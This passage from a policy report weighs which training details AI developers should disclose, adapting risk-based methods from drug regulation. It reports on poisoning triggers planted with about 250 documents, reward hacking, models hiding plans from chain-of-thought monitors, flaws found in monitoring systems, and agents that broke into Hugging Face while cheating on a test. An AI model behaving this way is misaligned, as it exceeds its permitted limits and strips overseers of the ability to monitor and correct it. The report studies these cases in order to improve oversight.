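Experiments on pre-training are rarer because each one requires training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights to test whether removing text about dangerous biology would leave a model ignorant of it. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a second model for review and removed 5.0% of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

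The filtered models did no better than chance on one kind of test about the biology that the filter targeted, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to undo the filtering with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still lacked the filtered knowledge. Safeguards added after pre-training had failed after less than a tenth as much further training. This resistance to further training is especially important for models with public weights.

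Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a web search. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and trained the model further. The test questions measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one.

The largest models in this line of research are still small. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew to about 7 billion weights. It warns that the trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Frontier developers are in the best position to test whether this happens. Several say they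 filter their data, but as of August 2025, none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result, according to O'Brien and colleagues.

Small amounts of text can also do harm when somebody adds them deliberately. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that contained a small number of tampered documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The tampered text made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

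The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, since producing gibberish is fairly harmless. The number of tampered examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, although most people would have expected a larger dataset to dilute the poison. Further training on clean data weakened the effect in some of the experiments. No one has published a similar test on a frontier-sized pre-training run, so the number needed may still grow with size beyond 13 billion weights.

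### Would a careful developer have listed these details beforehand?

Data filtering is the easiest training detail to recognize as relevant to safety. A developer worried about biological weapons would list its filter for texts about dangerous biology and how much the filter removed.

OpenAI could also have listed the new reward signal, which used user ratings, before updating GPT-4o. It knew that rewards shape behaviour and had already discussed sycophancy, but it had no launch test for it. Under the drug method, a developer that leaves sycophancy off its list of critical quality attributes has no reason to call the user ratings critical. The list would also have needed to include the signals' relative weights, since each change looked fine on its own.

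Developers could partly have anticipated poisoning, because they knew that strangers can edit the web. A careful developer would have listed its data sources and its checks for tampering, but it might well have set the wrong limit on unverified data. Even a limit of 0.001% would allow more than six times the share of tampered text in the training data of Souly's largest model.

A careful developer would also have listed flaws in reinforcement learning tasks, because researchers had known about reward hacking for years. But it would probably have expected a model that cheats at coding to be bad at coding, not to sabotage safety research. It would have been unlikely to list the exact wording of the instructions, and if it had, it would probably have thought that instructions permitting the model to cheat were the dangerous ones.

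The insecure code dataset is harder to judge. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning on harmful material could undo safety training, and that even harmless material could weaken it. So the rule from drug regulation, to list anything whose effect can't be ruled out, would have required listing the dataset. A team ranking risks from experience would more likely have treated it as a threat to the security of the model's code. The team would have been even less likely to list the number of training steps or the learning rate, which look like matters of cost and efficiency.

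Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which developers would not have known to record a detail that mattered. Before 2025, a developer that had removed everything except numbers from its data would reasonably have considered the data safe. It might have recorded which model generated the numbers, but it would have had no reason to record whether that model started from the same weights as the model trained on them.

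Experts are best at judging training details whose danger is visible in the content, such as texts about pathogens. They are worse at judging settings, wording and the history of the models that helped with training. A developer would also be likely to leave these out of a short safety document.

### How strong is the evidence for each detail?

In the table, "strong" evidence means that more than one team has found the effect and at least one of them used a commercial or very large model. "Partial" means that the effect appeared in such a model but its cause or conditions are still in doubt.

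| Training detail | Evidence | Where researchers or developers saw an effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or harmful answers in fine-tuning data | Strong | GPT-4o and open models with 3 to 671 billion weights | Very different results between models |
| Amount of fine-tuning and learning rate | Strong | GPT-4o and open models up to 671 billion | Safe values differ from model to model |
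| Flaws that let a model cheat in reinforcement learning | Strong | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI; Llama 3.3 | How far the misbehaviour spreads |
| Graders that reward wrong answers | Partial | o3-mini | One team |
| Instructions about cheating during reinforcement learning | Partial | An Anthropic model; Llama 3.3 | One replication found no benefit |
| User ratings as a reward, and their weight | Partial | GPT-4o in public use | OpenAI changed several things at once |
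| Which model wrote the training data | Partial | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several open models | May depend on the method of fine-tuning |
| Whether teacher and student share starting weights | Mainly small models | Mostly models with up to 1 billion weights | Other pairs can also transfer traits, but weakly |
| Filters for dangerous knowledge | Small models only | Up to about 7 billion | Larger models may need fewer examples |
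| Number of tampered documents in pre-training | Small models only | Up to 13 billion | The behaviour tested was mostly harmless |
| Proportions of the pre-training mix and order of its stages | None here | – | – |
| Removal of duplicates and personal information | None here | – | – |
| Choice of preference pairs | None here | – | – |
| Mergers of several versions of a model | None here | – | – |
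| Crashes and instability during training | None here | – | – |

The last five rows list kinds of detail that the Olmo 3 team published. None of the experiments above changed any of these details to measure the effect on misbehaviour. Researchers have studied some of them for other reasons (work on memorisation has examined duplicates, for example), and companies may have run private tests.

Cost explains part of the pattern, since university teams can afford many fine-tuning runs but not a frontier pre-training run. The blank rows therefore reflect what researchers can afford to test more than what is safe. One row that is now filled, on which model wrote a list of random numbers used in training, would have been blank until 2025.

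## How could disclosure be chosen by risk?

A developer can use risk to choose which training details to disclose. It starts with the harms it needs to prevent, then works out which behaviours guard against them and which training choices could change those behaviours. Published proposals for AI already cover the beginning and end of this procedure. The middle step, ranking the training details and deciding what to do about the untested ones, has to be borrowed from drug regulation.

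### What existing proposals ask for

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions about the models that developers use internally for sensitive work, including AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining training systems. The questions cover these models even if they are also available to the public.

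| Category | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing that goes to running these models; large differences in ability from public models |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how |
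| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment and monitorability |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for employees; worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

They suggest starting with four of these: differences in ability, safeguards, the behaviours the company watches for, and expert review of the training pipeline. Only expert review concerns how the company trains its models. It is a good choice because review can stop one model's faults from reaching the next, and disclosing it as a percentage would tell competitors very little. Charnock and colleagues think it may still be better to give this figure only to regulators, since it could reveal gaps in oversight.

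They chose the questions by reading earlier research, looking at what companies already disclose, and judging which information would reduce the known risks. They considered asking how many internal deployments a company has and how long each has run, but gave these questions lower priority. They didn't score the candidate questions, so another team could reasonably choose different ones.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has examples of exemplary reporting and 28 criteria in six categories, including the threat a test represents, how the developer built and graded the test, and how it interprets the results. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge existing reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark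 evaluations?* (2025) did with three frontier model reports from spring 2025. STREAM covers tests, not training, but a developer needs well-described tests before it can show that a training detail is harmless.

Developers could also use a safety case to decide what to disclose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a developer's structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

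OpenAI applied the idea to training in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site, list many of the guidelines:

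- AI agents and people review the training datasets.
- Graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and automated graders can't see the chain of thought.
- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set blocking thresholds.
- Developers store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.
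- Developers can trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers.
- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and most describe things to do, not things to disclose. But following each one would produce facts worth disclosing, such as how many tasks the reviewers inspected and how many they rejected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

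In a safety case, a training detail is important if the argument depends on it. If a developer argues that it would notice a dangerous plan in the model's chain of thought, the developer has to show that training didn't teach the model to hide such plans. Whether graders could see the chain of thought during training is therefore critical, even though the developer might never have put it on a list of dangerous settings.

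### How FDA scales documentation to risk

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar approach for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence for regulators. According to *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, a company first defines the question it wants the model to answer and exactly how it will use the result. It then assesses the risk based on both how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

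Suppose a model checks whether vials contain enough of an injected drug. The consequence of an error could be serious, since patients might get the wrong dose. But the model has less influence if staff also measure samples from every batch.

The company then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The documentation covers the model's design, training data and tuning, and the amount of work depends on the risk. If the evidence is too weak, the company can reduce the model's influence, for example by adding another source of evidence. It also has to report later changes to the model, as it would other changes after approval. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) similarly call for oversight in proportion to risk, traceable records of data and processing, and plain-language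 information for users and patients.

A general-purpose model doesn't support one defined decision, so a developer can't copy this approach directly. But the developer can ask how much its safety argument depends on a particular training detail. If a data filter is its main reason for claiming that a model can't help with pathogens, the filter has a lot of influence and deserves a thorough description. The filter would have less influence if other safeguards would still work without it.

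### Seven steps from harms to disclosures

A developer could combine these ideas with the drug method as follows.

1. Name the harms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides a published example. OpenAI prioritises capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (out of reach without frontier AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. The list should include harms during training itself, because risks now emerge before release, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) points out.

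2. Name the safety properties that guard against each harm, and choose a way to measure each one. These properties correspond to a drug's critical quality attributes.

3. List the training details that could affect each property. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, and that if they draw it too small, they never address some of the risks. For an AI model, the boundary should include any other models that wrote its training data or graded its answers.

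4. Score each detail for severity, occurrence and detectability, as drug companies do. Here, severity is how bad it would be if the safety property failed, occurrence is how likely the training detail is to make it fail, and detectability is how likely the developer's tests are to miss the failure.

5. Keep untested details on the list. If a developer has no evidence about a detail, it doesn't invent a score. It includes the detail and states that nobody has tested its effect on safety.

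6. Choose a level of detail. A "full" entry explains how something works, what the developer checked and what it found. A "setting" entry gives only the value and how it differs from the previous model. A "record" entry stays in the developer's files. A detail gets a full entry if its severity is 8 or higher, or if the safety argument depends heavily on it.

7. State which later changes require an update. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report whenever a company significantly changes how it uses internal models, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsidering its most important model reports at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

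The published AI proposals provide precedents for naming harms, measuring some safety properties, varying the level of detail and updating reports. They don't rank training details by their effect on each property or specify what to do with untested details. Those two steps are adapted from the drug method. The three levels of entry and the severity cut-off of 8 are illustrative, and a regulator could reasonably choose others.

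### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release Larch 2, a model that writes software and does office work. The company names three harms the model could cause: helping someone make a biological weapon, damaging computer systems by acting outside its instructions, and misleading users by telling them what they want to hear. It then chooses four safety properties. Larch 2 should give no useful help with pathogens, stay within its instructions, be honest with users, and reveal its plans in its chain of thought so that a monitor can catch problems.

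The company considers ten training details. All the figures are invented.

| Training detail | Property at risk | Severity × occurrence × detectability | Level | Entry in the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for texts about pathogens | No help with pathogens | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 | Full | How it works; it removed 5% of documents and missed 4% of the dangerous ones in a hand-checked sample |
| Share of code in the pre-training mix | Unknown | Not scored | Setting | 18%, up from 12%; effect on safety untested |
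| Restart after a crash in pre-training | Unknown | Not scored | Setting | Resumed from a copy six hours old; effect on safety untested |
| Model that wrote the fine-tuning answers | Staying within instructions | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 | Full | An early version of Larch 2 with the same starting weights; its known faults |
| Learning rate and number of steps in fine-tuning | Staying within instructions | 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 | Setting | Both values, and the previous model's |
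| Order of topics in fine-tuning | Honesty with users | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 | Record | None; the experiments stay on file |
| Flaws in coding tasks that let the model cheat | Staying within instructions | 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 | Full | Flaws in 31 of 2,000 inspected tasks, and what the company did about them |
| Weight of user ratings in the reward | Honesty with users | 4 × 8 × 5 = 160 | Setting | 5% of the total reward, up from zero |
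| Graders' access to the chain of thought | Revealing its plans | 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 | Full | No exposure in 1,000 random samples of what the graders received |
| Expert review of changes to the training code | All four | 8 × 4 × 7 = 224 | Full | Experts reviewed 62% of changes; how they did it |

The procedure keeps nine of the ten details, so it doesn't make the document much shorter at first. It mainly determines how much the company writes about each one. The company leaves out the order of topics because it repeated the fine-tuning several times with only the order changed and found no effect on safety.

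The pathogen filter has the lowest score of the five details with full entries, even though it guards against the worst harm. Its score is low because the company expects it to fail rarely and would probably notice if it did. A company that ranked details only by total score might give the filter a single line.

The entries also show the limits of the checks. If 1,000 random samples contain no exposed chains of thought, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. A check of that size would have caught the larger of Anthropic's two errors but probably not the smaller one, so the entry gives the number of samples.

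Finally, the company commits to updating the document if it changes a grader, resumes reinforcement learning after release, or discovers that one of its checks was wrong. It doesn't have to report a new order of topics. Even if nothing changes, it confirms every 90 days that the document is still accurate.

### How one point can reverse a ranking

In the example, the graders' access to the chain of thought scores 162 and the weight of user ratings scores 160. If a reviewer rated the detectability of the graders' access 8 instead of 9, its score would fall to 144 and the order would reverse. Raising the severity of the user ratings from 4 to 5 would also reverse the order, because their score would rise to 200. A team might easily make that change after reading about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Half of the twelve possible one-point changes to the six ratings would reverse the order.

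If every rating could be wrong by one point, the score for the chain of thought could range from 64 to 300 and the score for user ratings from 84 to 270, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Multiplying the ratings also treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a 4, although the raters probably meant only that it was worse.

Developers shouldn't use the scores as a cut-off for disclosure, because a rule requiring disclosure above 161 would include one of these details and exclude the other for no good reason. Publishing the three ratings separately, with a sentence explaining each, helps because readers who disagree about how hard an error is to detect can then argue about that instead of whether 162 is a high number.

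### List it, clear it or monitor it

In the drug industry's blending example, a company can list a process parameter because nobody has studied it, remove it from the list after experiments, or rely on an instrument that measures the result directly. Each option would require different evidence from an AI developer.

To list an untested detail, a developer needs only accurate records of what it did, how this differed from the last model, and whether anyone has tested the effect. If the share of code in a data mix later turns out to affect honesty, investigators can use the list to work out which models to check. But readers get a long list with little guidance on what matters.

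An AI developer that clears a training detail would gain the right to leave it out of the document, whereas a drug company that clears a detail gains only the freedom to change it. This would give developers a reason to study the details they most want to keep secret, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

Clearing a detail requires experiments that change only that detail. The developer of Larch 2 would need several training runs from the same base model, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that an effect may appear in some runs but not others. If a harmful effect appears in half of runs, a developer that does one run will miss it half the time, but a developer that does five will miss it only about 3% of the time.

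Measuring failure rates precisely would also take many test tasks. If a model passes 300 out of 300, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A developer would need about 3,800 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 3% at the usual level of statistical significance. The results would also be misleading if the model recognised the tests and behaved better because of it.

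These experiments are realistic for many fine-tuning details, but developers will probably rarely be able to clear a pre-training detail completely. They should repeat the most important experiments for each new generation of models.

The AI equivalent of the blender's analyser is a program that watches what a model does and raises an alarm. OpenAI has disclosed quite a lot about its own monitor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. The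 monitor covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds an estimated 20% to the computing these models use while running.

This shows how a developer can describe a monitor in some detail without revealing how to evade it. But coverage, speed and cost don't show how well the monitor works. To show that, a developer would have to plant examples of misbehaviour and report how many the monitor caught, including when a model was trying to evade it. Even a good catch rate may not be enough. If a monitor catches 95% of serious violations and a model attempts 40 during a training run, the monitor has about an 87% chance of missing at least one.

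A monitor also can't replace all disclosure about training, because training affects how well the monitor works. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI therefore proposes that the industry's first common capability threshold focus on whether people can monitor the models. So a developer that relies on a monitor could leave out some training settings, but would still have to disclose anything that might teach the model to evade the monitor, such as graders with access to the chain of thought. The developer would also have to report changes to the monitor, just as a drug company needs approval to change its analyser.

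Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch violations. Developers can usually describe alignment practices without exposing a specific weakness, but a detailed description of a monitor might help an attacker or a misaligned model. They therefore recommend publishing a general account and sharing the details only with trusted outsiders.

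### What if the developer does the scoring?

A developer could give a detail low ratings to avoid writing about it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have weak incentives to mislead because a written report could later be used against them. This seems optimistic for risk scores, because a rating of 3 instead of 7 is an opinion that the developer can defend even after something goes wrong, whereas a false statement about a data source can be exposed.

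The procedure reduces this problem because a developer can't remove an untested detail just by rating it harmless; only experiments can justify removing it. The developer could still understate a detail's severity to avoid writing a full entry, so someone else should review the severity rating in particular, as regulators do for drugs.

OpenAI's guidelines would let any of several senior managers veto a training run, but those managers all work for the company. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggests also giving vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they aren't all held at the same level of management. Outside reviewers would be more independent. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research use relevant training data and saved versions of its models to assess whether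 training had given them a reason to subvert safeguards. Such reviewers could also check a developer's severity ratings.

### What about risks nobody has thought of?

A team can't score a danger it hasn't imagined, so unknown risks effectively score zero. In a related criticism of OpenAI's guidelines, Mowshowitz worries about safety arguments that rely on listing the remaining risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access.

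OpenAI's criteria for choosing harms could make the problem worse. A risk must be measurable to become a priority in its Preparedness Framework, yet new dangers are often hard to measure. The company partly addressed this with research categories for possible dangers that didn't yet meet all the criteria, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. A disclosure procedure needs something similar, so that developers don't leave out a harm just because they have no good test for it.

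Keeping untested details on the list covers many of the remaining cases. But it doesn't help with details that nobody would think to list, such as shared starting weights before researchers discovered subliminal learning.

The best protection against such omissions is for developers to keep much fuller records than they have to disclose. If researchers discover a new danger, the developer can look up the relevant details for old models and add them to their documents. Long objects more fundamentally that safety engineering may not work for advanced AI at all until people solve some basic scientific problems about how such systems behave. If he is right, a careful list of training details would still help people investigate failures, but it wouldn't show that a model was safe.

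### Is a fixed list easier to enforce?

A fixed list lets an official see when a company has left a box empty, and it makes every company answer the same questions. Under a risk-based rule, the official first has to decide whether the company was right to consider a detail unimportant. Charnock and colleagues describe the same trade-off in timing, and they propose using both scheduled reports and reports after significant changes. Scheduled reports are probably simpler to enforce and easier to verify, while reports after significant changes can be more informative but rely on companies to notice and admit those changes.

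But fixed lists go out of date, and companies have little reason to volunteer anything that isn't on them. Charnock and colleagues worry that their own proposal could become a ceiling on what developers disclose. STREAM also expects revisions as the science of testing improves.

A required list and disclosure chosen by risk work better together. A regulator could require every developer to disclose a short list of details, such as flaws in reinforcement learning tasks, whether graders could see the chain of thought, which models wrote training data, and any training errors the developer found. The developer would then add other details based on risk and explain any that it removed. The regulator could enforce the list immediately and add to it whenever experiments or accidents showed that another training detail affects safety.

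## Who should see which details, and who checks them?

A training detail can be critical to safety but useful only to some readers. A customer can do very little with 1,000 samples of what a model's graders received, but an evaluator can check whether they include the model's chains of thought. Under tiered disclosure, a developer gives each kind of reader the details they need to make decisions. But fewer people can then notice a mistake or a lie, so somebody has to check the details that the public can't see.

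### What does each reader need?

| Reader | Main decision | Training details that help | Details the reader can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to use the model, trust its developer or call for new rules | Kinds of data, purposes of filters, errors the developer found, and what it withheld | Data mix, settings, reward code |
| Customers who build on the model | Whether it suits their product, and what to test again after an update | Origin and gaps of the data, known faults, changes since the last version | Full datasets, failed experiments |
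| Independent evaluators | Whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims | Samples of data and of what graders received, saved versions of the model, training tasks that resemble the tests | Customer data |
| Governments | Whether to prepare for a model, investigate it or restrict it | Plans before training, compute, dangerous data, errors; anything relevant after an accident | Routine settings, until an investigation needs them |

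The public includes people with different questions. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that investors decide where to put their money, while civil society groups need to know how a company affects people. Safety researchers lose the most from a short public document because they could use almost any training detail.

Customers need documentation to meet their own legal duties, as Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) points out. They also need to know when a model changes. If OpenAI had announced in April 2025 that users' ratings now affected GPT-4o's training rewards, a company running a mental health app on the model would have had good reason to retest the app, and wouldn't have needed to know the exact weight of those ratings.

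Evaluators need evidence more than explanations. If a developer writes that its graders never saw the chain of thought, an evaluator has to check whether that is true.

### What should governments know before training starts?

In 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training. They also agreed to share more detailed information with trusted parties, such as their home governments, when they couldn't publish it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes eight things they could share:

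- when they expect training to start and end
- how much compute they expect to use
- what the pre-training data contains, such as biological sequences, and how they guard against poisoning
- how capable they expect the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how they will monitor the model during training
- where the chips are, who owns them, how much computing power they provide and where their energy comes from
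- how they protect the training run from spies and saboteurs
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long.

Early notice lets evaluators keep staff free for when training ends and lets governments prepare their cyber defences. Belfield thinks giving it would add little work because companies already have this information when they start an expensive training run.

He is less definite about who should see what. He thinks companies should tell the public whether their security is adequate but give the details only to trusted parties, and he sees little reason to hide who will do the evaluations. For dates, compute and data, he describes the benefits and drawbacks of publishing but doesn't say which are greater.

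Officials could also check some of these figures against each other. Suppose a developer plans to run 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, it will perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. At six operations per weight per token, that is enough to train a model with 1 trillion weights on about 52 trillion tokens. If the developer reported the same chips and dates but only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold, it would have to explain what the chips would be doing most of the time.

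This check catches inconsistent figures, but a developer could carefully fabricate consistent ones. It also can't reveal anything about rewards or graders, which aren't among Belfield's eight items.

### How do the other proposals differ?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the earlier proposal by Kolt and colleagues, covers reward functions, but only governments would see them. In its appendix on biology, only governments would get a list of all the biology-related training data, but independent experts and other developers would learn whether the developer had excluded papers on dangerous biology. A developer could therefore tell its rivals about a precaution without giving them its data.

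The proposal works less well for accidents. Reports to other developers would describe what went wrong but leave out the model's training methods and data. That is enough if a criminal misused a model. But if the fault came from training, as with Anthropic's exposed chains of thought, other developers would need to know about the training method to check for the same mistake.

*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, covers what companies should put in their regular public reports about governance, strategy, risk management and performance. It deals with whole companies instead of individual models. It uses the test from financial reporting, whether a fact could change readers' decisions. It even advises companies to ignore a reporting requirement when the information would fail that test,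 because unnecessary detail can hide what matters.

An investor might learn from a company's reports to investors that it faces lawsuits over its training data, but probably not how it filters that data. Investors could use better information. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings in which American companies reported AI-related events to investors. About two thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. The paper proposes a separate heading for AI incidents, modelled on an existing rule for cyberattacks.

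The three proposals are mostly compatible because they apply at different times. Belfield's applies to a training run before it begins, Kolt and colleagues' to models and accidents, and Partnership on AI's to a company's regular reporting. None of them would give the public details of how a developer rewards its models.

### What can outsiders check?

| Developer's claim | Check using only the model | Check using training records | What still rests on the developer's word |
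|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives no useful help with pathogens | Ask it for help in many ways | Look for training tasks that resemble the tests | That customers get the same version |
| A filter removed dangerous texts | Test what the model knows | Search the data and run the filter again | That the files contain all the data |
| Graders never saw the chain of thought | No conclusive check | Read the reward code and samples of what graders received | That the records cover every run |
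| Training took 10²⁶ operations | A rough estimate at best | Compare training logs with chip use and electricity bills | That no other run contributed |
| The company changed a reward for safety reasons | None | Read messages and test results from the time | Motives that nobody wrote down |

Someone who can only send prompts to a model must infer from its outputs how it was trained. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, its training data almost certainly contained that passage. The data may also have contained passages the model can't reproduce, because models don't memorise most of their data. Similarly, a model that fails questions about pathogens may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it.

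An outsider with the weights can do more, such as training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their filtered models to see whether the missing knowledge would come back easily. But weights don't include a record of how the developer produced them.

Tests of behaviour can also be badly designed. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, which look for signs that a model secretly works against people's intentions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions.

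Training records allow much stronger checks. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a test of whether a developer's records match its model. The developer hands over its data, its code and versions of the model saved during training. An inspector can then repeat a few short stretches of training to check that each leads from one saved version to the next. Models also tend to predict text unusually well just after training on it, so the inspector can check whether the data came in the claimed order. The method worked on small language models but is much less reliable for detecting small additions to the data. This is a serious gap, because Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a trigger.

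A developer can also prove that it hasn't rewritten its records. It could compute a digital fingerprint of its logs every day and file the fingerprint with a regulator while keeping the logs private. An inspector who later asked for the logs could detect any change, because their fingerprint would no longer match the one on file. This wouldn't prove that the logs were accurate or complete in the first place.

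### What can records add after an attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR and Redwood Research documented the incident.

Investigators need records of the agents' actions to reconstruct the attack. A system card published before the attack might have warned that the model was good at hacking, but it couldn't have described what the agents did.

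Those records may still not show why training produced agents that would carry out an attack. For future incidents, METR proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Tom's Guide notes that such oversight is voluntary and that companies largely control what outsiders see, so all of this depends on the company's cooperation.

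METR and Redwood Research also tried a more general kind of access at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher to review the company's system for monitoring its agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

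### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these "embedded" evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models develop during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

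Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and Mowshowitz describes the terms. The table compares two of these arrangements with two projects that began before the promises, including the study behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

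| Project | Outside team | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Two researchers for three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff; escorted on site, with devices that stayed there | A 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad public summary; the evaluators couldn't reveal redactions |
| METR's study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, August–October | A METR team for about 11 weeks | Figures on pre-training, reinforcement learning and compute; scores of unreleased models; interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could reveal that it had, and whether this affected the findings |
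| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto over findings on risk; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people for four months | Selected models and saved versions, relevant training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

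Excluding model architecture is a fairly small loss, since most of the training details known to affect safety concern data and rewards. It would matter more if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when there is a strong reason.

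Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. It is developing three levels, and evaluators at the lowest investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.

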